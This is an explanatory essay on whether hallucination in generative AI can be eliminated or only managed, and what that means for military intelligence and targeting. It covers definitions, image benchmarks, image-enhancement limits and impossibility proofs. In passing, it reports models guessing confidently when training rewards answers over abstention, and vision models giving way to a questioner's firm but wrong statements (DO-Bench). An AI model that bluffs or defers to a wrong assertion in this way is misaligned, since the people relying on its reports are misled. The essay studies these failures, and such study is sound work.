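# Can hallucination in generative AI be eliminated or only managed, and what follows for military use

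## What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is plausible content that a generative model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source supplied to the model. A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material by sampling from patterns learned from data. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on generative language models, and their hallucinations include invented court rulings, nonexistent books and wrong dates of birth, written as fluently as their correct answers. Armed forces have begun to use such models for intelligence reports, planning and choosing targets, so it matters whether developers can eliminate these errors or only make them rarer. Researchers have given opposite answers, largely because they define hallucination differently.

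### How a language model produces an answer

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any opening stretch the model gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given what came before". During pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that the tokens which really do come next receive a higher probability. The product of this stage is a base model. Nothing in the procedure marks a sentence as true or false. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, the model meets only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall distribution.

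Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more probable. This removes many errors that the base model picks up from its training text, such as popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It can also teach abstention, or declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". But post-training only adjusts the same network and does not add a store of verified facts.

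To answer a question, the software draws a next token according to the probabilities, appends it, and repeats, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. An operator can set the software to take the most probable token every time, which makes the answer repeatable but no truer. A database reports when it has no matching record, but a language model always has a most probable continuation, so missing information does not stop it from producing an answer. "I don't know" is one possible continuation, and it appears only if training has made it likely enough.

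### Birthdays, dissertations and the letter D

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes a simple example of hallucination. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

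They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. Kalai wrote *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. ChatGPT's answer is arguably the worst for a reader, because the correct university and nearly correct year make a nonexistent title more believable.

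The other question was how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3, and other companies' models gave answers as high as 7. The question contained all the information needed. The model erred because it receives the word in chunks, roughly D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Writing out steps would not have recovered a birthday that was absent from the training data, so two answers that look equally wrong can need quite different fixes.

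These trials took place in May 2025. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by the same group, reports that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, but it also gives an example from November 2025. Asked what PGGB stands for, GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 described an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context. Invented book and article references are harder to explain by missing data alone, since publications tend to appear many times in training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network itself may be at fault, because it stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same text.

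### Unfaithful and untrue

Researchers call an error intrinsic when it contradicts the prompt, as the letter count does. In a stock example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary has the regulator rejecting it. An extrinsic hallucination, such as the false birthday, conflicts with or goes beyond something outside the prompt, either the training data or the world.

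The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination come from work on automatic summaries, where they meant something slightly different. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted as a hallucination any part of a summary that the source document did not support. An intrinsic hallucination garbled material from the document, and an extrinsic one added material from elsewhere. The researchers gave trained annotators 500 BBC articles, each with one-sentence summaries by four systems and by BBC journalists. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were factually wrong. The systems are long obsolete, but the study still matters because it shows that a hallucination, by this definition, can be true. One journalist's summary correctly mentioned the "2016" London mayoral election,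 which counted as a hallucination because the article never gave the year. Maynez and colleagues called such additions factual hallucinations and accepted them where they improved the summary.

A statement can be true and still unfaithful to its source. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a model is given a text that says Google was founded in 2001 and answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text. Whether "hallucination" should mean unfaithfulness or falsehood is a matter of choice, and benchmark designers have chosen differently. In *HalluLens*, a set of tests from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" only for conflict with the prompt or the training data, and call conflict with real-world facts a problem of "factuality". They reason that judging truth requires an outside authority, which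 may be disputed, whereas the prompt and the training data are fixed, so an output can in principle be checked against them. In practice, outsiders rarely have a model's training data, and HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a stand-in. Kalai and colleagues instead define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to fit all these usages into one scheme. Suppose a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where he lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would mark this as a hallucination, and one who works on general questions would not. Their remedy is to make evaluators state three things beforehand:

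- a reference world, meaning whatever settles what is true for the task: a document, a database, the position on a chessboard;
- a view, meaning the part of that world which the model can see;
- a conflict policy, meaning which source wins when two disagree.

Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. This scheme helps in assessing a vendor's statement that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%", which has no definite meaning until someone says which reference world the testers used. A model can become more faithful to documents while getting worse on facts. The drawback is that an unsupported claim nobody can check counts as unknown and so is left out of the count, although for Maynez and colleagues such claims were the typical hallucination.

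### Neighbouring errors and hard cases

An answer that was once true but is now false is the hardest to classify. HalluLens gives the example of a model with training data ending in September 2023 that still names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games. Bang and colleagues do not count this as a hallucination, because the model has reproduced its training data correctly, although "plausible falsehood", taken literally, does include it. There is good reason to treat outdated answers separately, because correcting them requires newer information, whereas a model that invents a birthday needs either the correct date or to decline to answer. The distinction may not matter to someone acting on a position report that was accurate last week, but it matters to whoever has to fix the system.

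Hallucination differs from ordinary misclassification in what the system produces. An image classifier that labels a bus as a tank has picked the wrong item from a fixed list, while a generative model composes the content and can add a unit number and a time of sighting. Kalai and colleagues use a mathematical link between the two to derive their lower limits on error, but a person reviewing the output faces a different task in each case. Bias is a skew across many outputs, each of which may be accurate on its own. A model that describes engineers as men nine times in ten may have said nothing false about any particular engineer.

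Deception also requires an aim to make someone believe something false. A model that gives a wrong birthday shows no such aim. If an enemy slips a forged report into the files a model draws its answers from, and the model summarises the forgery accurately, the deceiver is the enemy. Cossio classes adversarial attacks under factual errors and fabrications, while Liu and colleagues list them as a separate source of error. Separating them seems wiser, because defending a system against an opponent is a different job from making it reliable when nobody is interfering. However, the output alone will often not show whether an adversary caused the error.

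Liu and colleagues also want to separate out incentive errors, where a model can register its uncertainty but training has pushed it towards confident answers. This distinction is less convincing, because their formal definition depends only on whether a claim is false in the reference world. A false birthday stated confidently therefore counts as a hallucination whatever produced it. Excluding such guesses would also be odd, since Kalai and colleagues make them the main explanation of why hallucinations survive post-training.

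A guess that happens to be right is not a hallucination under the definition at the start of this section. OpenAI puts the odds of guessing a birthday at random at 1 in 365. If DeepSeek-V3 had guessed the correct autumn date, its answer would have been true, even though it came from the same process that produced 1 January. When the model is given a source document, a correct guess does count as a hallucination if the document doesn't support it, because it lacks support just as the "2016" did. Tests that count only false statements therefore give credit for lucky guesses, and a user cannot tell a lucky answer from a well-founded one.

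A summary of a false document is correct only if it attributes the false claims to the document. HalluLens includes a document which states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the document says they took place, it should answer "Mars", and "Paris" would be a hallucination. But if a summary says they took place on Mars without attributing the claim to the document, the model has stated a falsehood as fact. Intelligence analysts will recognise this problem because much of their work is separating what a source reported from what is true.

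Fiction is easier to classify. A short story written on request contains false sentences but does not present them as fact, so it does not count as hallucination. Kalai and colleagues make the same exception. The exception depends on the reader knowing that the text is fiction, and someone who reads a passage copied into another file may not know that.

### The dispute over the word

The term "hallucination" comes from psychiatry. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives its psychiatric meaning as vivid perception without an external stimulus. Before the term was applied to language models, computer vision researchers used it for a useful process, filling in plausible detail in a blurred picture of a face. Critics of the term object that a language model perceives nothing and so cannot misperceive.

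In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) propose the term "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. Frankfurt, in a passage quoted in Language Log's post *ChatGPT is bullshit*, distinguishes bullshit from lying because bullshit need not be false, but the bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. Hicks and colleagues separate "hard" bullshit, which requires an attempt to deceive, from "soft" bullshit, which does not. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they add that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its output is true, because it never tries to represent the world. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT isn't hallucinating, it's spreading soft bullshit*, they also worry that talk of hallucination suggests remedies that may not exist.

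Their account handles lucky guesses better than any definition based on falsehood. It is much less help to someone choosing between systems, because under it a model that errs once in ten answers is bullshitting exactly as much as one that errs once in ten thousand. Liu and colleagues note that one remedy, retrieval (fetching documents when the question is asked), substantially reduces false answers to factual questions.

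Tshilidzi Marwala makes a more political complaint in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* (2025). He argues that the word humanises software, makes a predictable fault sound mysterious, and shifts blame from developers to the machine. The point about blame matters most where errors can kill. His substitutes include "model confabulation", but confabulation is also a clinical term for the false memories of some patients with brain damage. Some AI researchers use the term more narrowly. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it for answers that a model gives without sufficient knowledge and that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. That definition covers the three birthdays but excludes a misconception that a model repeats every time. Liu and colleagues think it unrealistic to replace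 "hallucination" now, and they are probably right.

### Whether zero is conceivable

The definition of hallucination matters more than the choice of word. In their 2024 paper *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu and colleagues use the strictest definition available. According to Cossio, they assume a function that gives every input one correct output, and a model hallucinates if its output differs from the correct one on at least one input, however much training it has had. The definitions classify the cases as follows.

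| What counts | "I don't know" | A lucky true guess | An answer that has gone out of date | Can the count reach zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible falsehood (Kalai and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | Yes, with enough abstention |
| Conflict with prompt or training data (Bang and colleagues) | No | Yes, if no training data supports it | No | Yes, even for a model that repeats old errors |
| A false claim in a stated reference world (Liu and colleagues) | No | No | Depends on the date of the reference | Yes, relative to that reference |
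| Any mismatch with the one correct output (Xu and colleagues) | Yes, unless it is the correct output | No | Yes | No: every model fails on some task |

Whether a program hallucinates can depend on the definition used. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers some questions from a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums like 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates by their definition, but by that of Xu and colleagues it does so on nearly every question anyone could ask, because "I don't know" is not the correct output. OpenAI states that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain, while Cossio infers from the work of Xu and colleagues that developers must aim to manage hallucinations instead of eliminating them. These two claims are largely about different things.

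The database program is also nearly useless, and any promise to eliminate hallucination through abstention has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, that has to submit a form on a web page but has an internal picture of the page with no "Submit" button. If the agent reports that it is unsure how to proceed, it avoids hallucinating but still fails to submit the form.

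## Hallucination in models that read and make images

Suppose an aerial photograph shows one blurred vehicle on a road. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, may describe the vehicle and add an escort car that is not in the picture. An image enhancer may turn the blur into a sharp image of a missile launcher when the real vehicle was a fuel tanker. A conventional object detector, which draws boxes around things and labels each from a fixed list, may put a box marked "truck" around a shadow. People have called all three errors "hallucination", but the errors have different causes and need different remedies.

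### Measuring object hallucination

A vision-language model usually has three parts: a vision encoder, a connecting network and a language model. The encoder converts a picture into lists of numbers, and the connecting network puts those numbers into a form the language model can process alongside words. The language model then writes its answer as usual, but each token's probability also depends on the picture.

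Object hallucination means mentioning an object that is absent from the picture. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, proposed a measure called CHAIR, which has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

The count covered only 80 everyday objects in MSCOCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. One system captioned a photograph "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. CHAIRᵢ, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the photograph, was therefore one in three, or 0.33. Another system left out the bench and got the caption right. Yet CIDEr, a standard score based on similarity to human captions, gave the false caption 0.87 and the true one 0.54. Training a system to raise its CIDEr score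 often made it hallucinate more, in one case in 13.6% of captions instead of 8.4%. Across all the systems, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) showed a weakness of CHAIR: its scores depend on how the request is worded. LLaVA, an early open model, hallucinated at least one object in 32.7% of its captions when asked for "a short caption" and in 62.7% when asked for "a brief description". The descriptions were about 40% longer, which gave the model more chances to err.

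Their alternative, POPE, uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about objects in the image. The other half are about absent objects, which are chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the image. Even when the absent objects were chosen at random, a model called mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" 96% of the time and so scored only 53%, barely better than a coin toss.

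Both measures remain in use. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) reports CHAIR, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE. Other tests now also cover wrong attributes and wrong relations between objects, as *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes.

### When language habits override the picture

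Many hallucinated objects are things that usually appear in the kind of scene shown. One system that Rohrbach and colleagues tested captioned a plate of food as having "broccoli and a fork", although there was no fork. To find out why, the researchers trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the word model's top prediction was "fork". Systems that hallucinated more tended to make errors consistent with the word model's predictions. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models, where about half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common in the MSCOCO dataset.

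A habit learned in training can outweigh visible evidence. As a rough illustration, suppose training has made "two" a thousand times likelier than "three" as the number of a bird's legs, and a picture of a three-legged bird favours "three" by fifty to one. "Two" is still twenty times likelier, although a model does not literally perform this calculation. The habit gives the right answer for almost every photograph of a bird.

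*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on altered pictures of familiar subjects, including three-legged birds, five-legged dogs and Adidas-style logos with a fourth stripe. The questions were neutral, such as how many legs the animal had. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the altered pictures, their counting accuracy averaged 17%, and on the birds it was 1%. About 76% of all answers were wrong in the same way, giving what would have been correct for the unaltered subject. Blanking out the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which suggests that the surroundings had helped to trigger the familiar answer. A camouflaged or modified vehicle poses the same problem, because it resembles something common except in the detail that matters.

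The person asking can also push a model towards a wrong answer. For *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated 124 scenes, each with an unexpected object present and an expected one removed. They asked models whether each object was there, first neutrally and then after increasingly firm statements of the wrong answer, such as "I am certain there is no …". Many open models made more errors as the statements grew firmer, and larger models were not consistently more resistant. Cropping the picture around the object made most models miss it less often. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, scored between 85% and 89% overall. Some of the errors may reflect deference to the questioner more than any habit of language, but the result is equally bad for an analyst who writes an expectation into the question.

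In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 fields without supplying any images. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described the missing images with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. The invented details included car number plates. Without images, four models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy on six standard benchmarks. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model used the images.

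Asadi and colleagues prefer not to call it hallucination when a model describes an image it never received, because the model invents the whole input rather than a detail within it. It counts as hallucination under the definition used here, since no source supports the description. It is one of the few forms that engineers can largely eliminate, because ordinary software can check that an image has arrived before the model runs. That check does not help when the image arrives but the model mostly ignores it.

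### Current performance

The best models of late 2026 do much better on simple pictures but are not dependable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers in all, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

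Gemini 4 Neon was right 96.8% of the time on a single try and gave sixteen correct answers in a row 85.8% of the time. If its errors were random, the second figure would be only about 59%. The actual figure is higher because its errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every run, so repeating the question would not reveal those errors.

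Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects made up 23%. Counting five vehicles when there are six is also a hallucination, but neither CHAIR nor POPE would detect it. Only 8% of wrong answers came from solving the familiar version of a question or accepting a false premise. Language habits may therefore matter less than they did in 2025, though they could also have caused some of the miscounts.

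The 73% figure needs some care because 58% of the questions come with images, which gave models more chances to make visual errors. Another AI model assigned the causes, although a second one arrived at almost the same share. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the error rates do not apply to ordinary photographs. The comparison with people is still informative, because people did best on the visual questions, where models did worst. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested models on a separate set of 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

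Writing out more reasoning steps before answering helps much less with pictures than with text. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its sixteen-answer score by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 on vision, probably because more text cannot restore what the vision encoder missed. But Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools, so a model could not enlarge part of an image and examine it again. Wang and colleagues' cropping results suggest that this would help.

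Military users mostly need models to read overhead images, where a vehicle may be a few pixels wide and look much like its neighbours. Specialised tests have started to appear, including *RSHallu* (2026). *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) introduces RSHBench, which has 371 pairs of overhead images and questions about counts, locations and attributes. RSHBench counts any statement the image does not support as a hallucination, even if the final answer is correct. This rule suits intelligence work, where an analyst may pass on the description as well as the answer.

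Hallucination tests on radar images are much harder to find. Radar images record reflected radio waves, so metal can look very bright and tall objects can appear to lean towards the sensor. A good score on photographs of everyday objects, or even on ordinary satellite photographs, is therefore poor evidence of how well a model will read radar images.

### Why sharpening a picture adds detail

An analyst with only a few pixels of a vehicle may want software to enlarge them, but the detail was lost when the sensor took the picture. Each pixel records the average brightness of a patch of ground. If a patch contains sixteen smaller squares of different brightness, the sensor reduces sixteen values to one. Countless sets of sixteen values have the same average, so no calculation on that average can recover the real set. To produce a sharp picture, a program has to pick one of the possible sets,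 which it does based on what similar patches looked like in its training images.

In a satellite picture where each pixel covers two metres by two, a truck 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide covers about five pixels. Enlarging the picture eight times in each direction turns these into 320 pixels, all derived from five measurements. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that of the vehicles in the training images that would shrink to the same five pixels, 60% are fuel tankers, 30% are buses and 10% are missile launchers.

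| How the program fills in the detail | What it draws | How often the type is right |
|---|---|---|
| Averages all the possibilities | A blurred oblong | It shows no type |
| Picks the likeliest possibility | Always a tanker | 60% |
| Draws one at random, in proportion | A tanker, bus or launcher | 46% (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) |

Over many pictures, the random draw gives the most realistic results, because tankers, buses and launchers appear in their true proportions. But it is wrong more often than the program that always draws a tanker, and when it draws a launcher, the real vehicle is something else nine times in ten. The program that always draws a tanker, however, shows every real launcher as a tanker.

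Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved a general version of this conflict. They call the average difference between a restored image and the true one its distortion, E[Δ(X, X̂)], where X is the true image and X̂ the restored one. Perceptual quality is how closely restored images as a group resemble real images as a group. They measure it by a distance between the two distributions, d(p_X, p_X̂), which is zero when the restored images are perfectly realistic. The best realism possible at a given level of distortion D is then

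P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Demanding less distortion leaves fewer programs to choose from, so the smallest achievable distance can only stay the same or grow. Near the limit, a program can make its images more accurate only by making them look less real, and vice versa, whatever the measure of distortion. Realism alone does not guarantee accuracy. Blau and Michaeli point out that a program that ignored its input and returned random genuine photographs would score perfectly on realism.

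In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) use a stricter standard, under which the outputs for each degraded image must match the range of scenes that could have produced it. They prove that perfect realism then at least doubles the unavoidable uncertainty about the true image. They measure uncertainty by the error's entropy power, a measure of spread from information theory, but the doubling is easier to see with squared error. If the possible scenes vary around their average with variance V, a program that returns the average has an expected squared error of V. A program that returns a random possible scene has an expected squared error of 2V, because its output and the true scene both vary around the average.

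When a picture is only slightly blurred, V is small and doubling it does little harm, but V is large when a truck covers only five pixels. Several pictures of the same truck from slightly different positions can reduce V because they add new measurements. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes the same conflict in compression. Drone video compressed for a poor radio link could therefore also arrive with invented texture if a generative model rebuilds it.

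Many image generators use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024), Aithal and colleagues showed that these models can also hallucinate by blending separate clusters, or modes, of their training data. Near the boundary between two clusters, the correct direction for removing noise changes abruptly, but the network learns a smoother change, so some samples end up between the clusters. Models they trained on images of simple shapes produced combinations that never occurred in the data. In the truck example, a model might produce a vehicle that no army owns, with a tanker's cab and a launcher's tubes.

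Better networks could reduce this blending. Aithal and colleagues found that when it happens, the model's intermediate estimates fluctuate unusually near the end of the process. In their artificial datasets, filtering out images with these fluctuations removed over 95% of the hallucinations and kept 96% of the valid images. No such filter can distinguish a real launcher from a well-drawn false one, because the five pixels fit both.

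An enhancer can still avoid presenting invented detail as fact by leaving the blur, showing several possible vehicles side by side, or marking the areas it had to fill in. These options are the visual equivalent of answering "I don't know". Cohen and colleagues cite methods that produce such markings with statistical guarantees, but the markings have to stay with the picture. If someone passes an unmarked enlargement to a vision-language model, the model may report a missile launcher that the enhancer invented and still be entirely faithful to the image it received.

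### Phantom braking

Self-driving cars sometimes brake hard for objects that do not exist and are hit from behind. Cummings, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, calls these false detections hallucinations and uses them as evidence of what could go wrong in weapons. She reports that missed detections account for about 10% of self-driving crashes in US federal data, and that false detections have caused twice as many. Possible causes of false detections include shadows, partly visible objects and a low sun.

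Cummings's usage has some merit. The car acts on an object that is not there, and the kind of software responsible makes no difference to the people in it. POPE also reduces object hallucination to a yes-or-no decision, which is close to what a detector makes. But a detector only scores candidate objects and reports those above a threshold, without composing any content. Engineers can raise that threshold to get fewer false alarms, though the detector will then miss more real objects. They have no equally direct control over a model that writes free text. Cummings separates object detection from generative AI and notes that self-driving cars do not necessarily contain the latter. Later, however, she equates hallucinations with "predictive errors" in neural networks of every kind, which stretches the word to cover any mistake.

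Phantom braking is therefore better described as a false alarm. A vision-language model that controlled a car's brakes and described a pedestrian on an empty road would be hallucinating in the full sense. The crash reports are good evidence that neural networks can misread a street in ways their makers did not foresee, but they cannot be used to estimate how often a generative model will invent a target. The word "hallucination" also draws attention away from the opposite error, which is missing something real. In March 2023 a self-driving Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Its sensors had detected the bus, but its software had in effect filtered out the rear section.

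## Whether every computable model must hallucinate

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives a widely cited proof that nobody can eliminate hallucination. The proof requires only that a language model be a computer program, so it holds however good the training data are and however engineers build the network. It adapts an argument that the mathematician Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

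### The diagonal argument

Xu and colleagues judge a model against a function f that gives each input one correct output. They require the model to be computable, meaning a program can work out each output in a finite number of steps. Because training changes a model, they treat the model after each training example as a separate state. By their definition, the model hallucinates if every state gets at least one input wrong. Eliminating hallucination would then require a training procedure that reaches an error-free state for every f.

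We can make one numbered list of all the states of all the models in some collection and another of all possible inputs, though both lists are endless. We define f so that its output on input k differs from state k's answer. State k is then wrong on input k, so every state on the list is wrong on at least one input. In the table below, the outputs are numbers, and the first version of f adds one to each answer on the diagonal, shown in bold.

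| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | **4** | 3 | 2 |
| State 1 | 5 | **2** | 9 |
| State 2 | 5 | 3 | **1** |
| f, made to differ from the diagonal | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| f, made to differ from every state so far | 5 | 4 | 10 |

With the first version of f, a state can still be right on most inputs. State 0, for example, is wrong on only one of the three. In the second version, the output on input k is one more than the largest answer given by states 0 to k, so state 0 is wrong on every input, state 1 is wrong from input 1 onwards, and state 2 is wrong from input 2 onwards.

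Xu and colleagues prove three theorems in this way:

- Theorem 1: for any collection of models that a program can list, there is a computable f on which every state of every model errs at least once.
- Theorem 2: there is also a computable f on which every one of those states errs on infinitely many inputs.
- Theorem 3: for any single computable model, there is a computable f on which all its states err, and one on which they err infinitely often.

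The collection in the first two theorems can include every existing language model, because all of them run in polynomial time (their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) and a program can list the functions that do. A model also cannot eliminate hallucination by checking its own work, because a model with a checking step is still a computable model.

### A truth built to defeat the model

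The mathematics is sound, but f is constructed in an odd way, because the proof takes the models' own answers and changes each one. Another theorem in the same paper shows this clearly. A model learns how the first 2n items in a ranking compare with one another, then must work out which of the next two ranks higher. The proof sets the ranking to the opposite of whatever the model answers. The training examples contain nothing about the two new items, so nobody could do better than guess. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, caricatures the set-up as a tester who asks for 1 + 1, hears "2", declares the answer is 3, retrains the model, hears "3" and declares the answer is 4.

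The function f is computable, so some program gets every value of f right, but that program is not on the list. The theorems rule out a universal learner, a single training procedure that would end up right whatever the truth might be. They leave open whether a particular model can be right about the one truth its users care about. Xu and colleagues conclude that real models must hallucinate because their formal world is part of the real one, but the proof does not show that f is among the questions that anyone asks.

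The theorems also depend on the strict definition, which counts "I don't know" and even a rewording of the correct answer as errors. If "I don't know" were always acceptable, the theorems would fail, because a program could give that reply to every question. Xu and colleagues write in a side note that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their result concerns models that eventually answer some question outside their training data. In one of their experiments, on ranking unfamiliar strings, they accepted "unknown" as correct when the examples had not included the strings.

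Xu and colleagues also reach the same conclusion in a less artificial way, using problems that need more time than any existing model spends. One is to list every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, since there are 2ⁿ such strings. In their tests of models from 2023 and 2024, the best GPT-4 versions succeeded up to six letters and failed at seven. But the seven-letter list has only 128 entries and 896 characters, so the time limit cannot explain the failure, and a few lines of ordinary code would print the list. They accept that Theorem 3 does not apply to a model that gets information about f from outside, such as from a database or a calculator.

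### Errors on infinitely many inputs can be rare

Suppose a model answers every input of up to 10,000 characters correctly and every longer input wrongly. There are infinitely many longer inputs, so the model errs infinitely often in the sense of Theorem 2. But if only one query in a million is longer than 10,000 characters, an office that sends 10,000 queries a day would get a wrong answer about once every 100 days. The diagonal argument shows that a model errs on infinitely many inputs, but not how often users enter them.

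Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turned this observation into a theorem. They proved that training can push the probability of hallucination below any chosen level above zero, whatever the truth is. Their proof uses a deliberately simple program, the Rote Memorizer. It stores training questions with their answers, repeats the stored answer when a question comes up again, and otherwise returns a blank. With enough examples, it will have stored nearly every question that anyone is likely to ask. The theorem makes no assumptions about grammar or meaning, but it does need the following:

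- Every training answer is acceptable, or at least the most frequent answer to each question is.
- The training questions come independently from the same distribution as the questions in use.
- There is enough training data.
- To know beforehand how much data is enough, developers must have a limit on how often long inputs occur.

"Enough" training data can be an absurd amount. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and the general guarantee for inputs of that length needs more examples than that. Training collections contain trillions of tokens, a number with 13 or 14 digits instead of 29. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with fewer examples than a threshold that grows exponentially with input length, there is, for any training method, some truth and some mix of queries for which it will be wrong at least half the time on average. They do not treat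 these amounts as a forecast, because real language has regularities that a model can exploit and that their proof ignores.

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that hallucinations that cause trouble in practice come from the data or the algorithm, not from the diagonal argument. That seems right, but it does not mean developers can bring the hallucination rate close to zero, since memorising 10²⁸ answers is impractical.

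Their paper also contains a stronger negative result than Theorem 3, a single truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. This truth cannot be computable, because a program that computed it would be one of the models on the list, and its answers would have to differ from its own answers. The construction avoids this contradiction because no program can produce the list of models. All programs can be listed in order, since they are finite texts, but a program that printed only the usable ones would have to exclude those that run forever on some input, which no program can do in general. Suzuki and colleagues allow for such a truth because nobody has shown that the correct answers to all natural-language questions are computable.

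*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) also considers the rate of errors rather than their number. An algorithm sees valid strings from an unknown language and has to keep producing new valid ones. Earlier work required the errors to stop eventually. If they may continue forever at a limited rate, the algorithm can handle collections of languages that it couldn't under the earlier requirement, and raising the limit adds more.

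### When conditions change or an opponent chooses the inputs

The error rate of one in a million applies to a particular stream of queries. If the office starts sending long documents and one query in ten exceeds 10,000 characters, the error rate rises to one in ten, even though the model is the same. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Suzuki and colleagues leave such differences out of their theorem. They are normal in war, because armies bring in new equipment, move to new ground and change their habits once fighting starts.

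An opponent can make the model fail more often than it would by chance. Someone who discovers that it fails above 10,000 characters can send only longer inputs, and every answer will be wrong. Software could block this attack by rejecting long inputs, but a real model's errors have no such clear boundary. Suzuki and colleagues defend neglecting very rare errors by comparing it with data compression, where engineers accept a tiny chance that a message cannot be recovered. The comparison holds only if nobody chooses messages to make the system fail.

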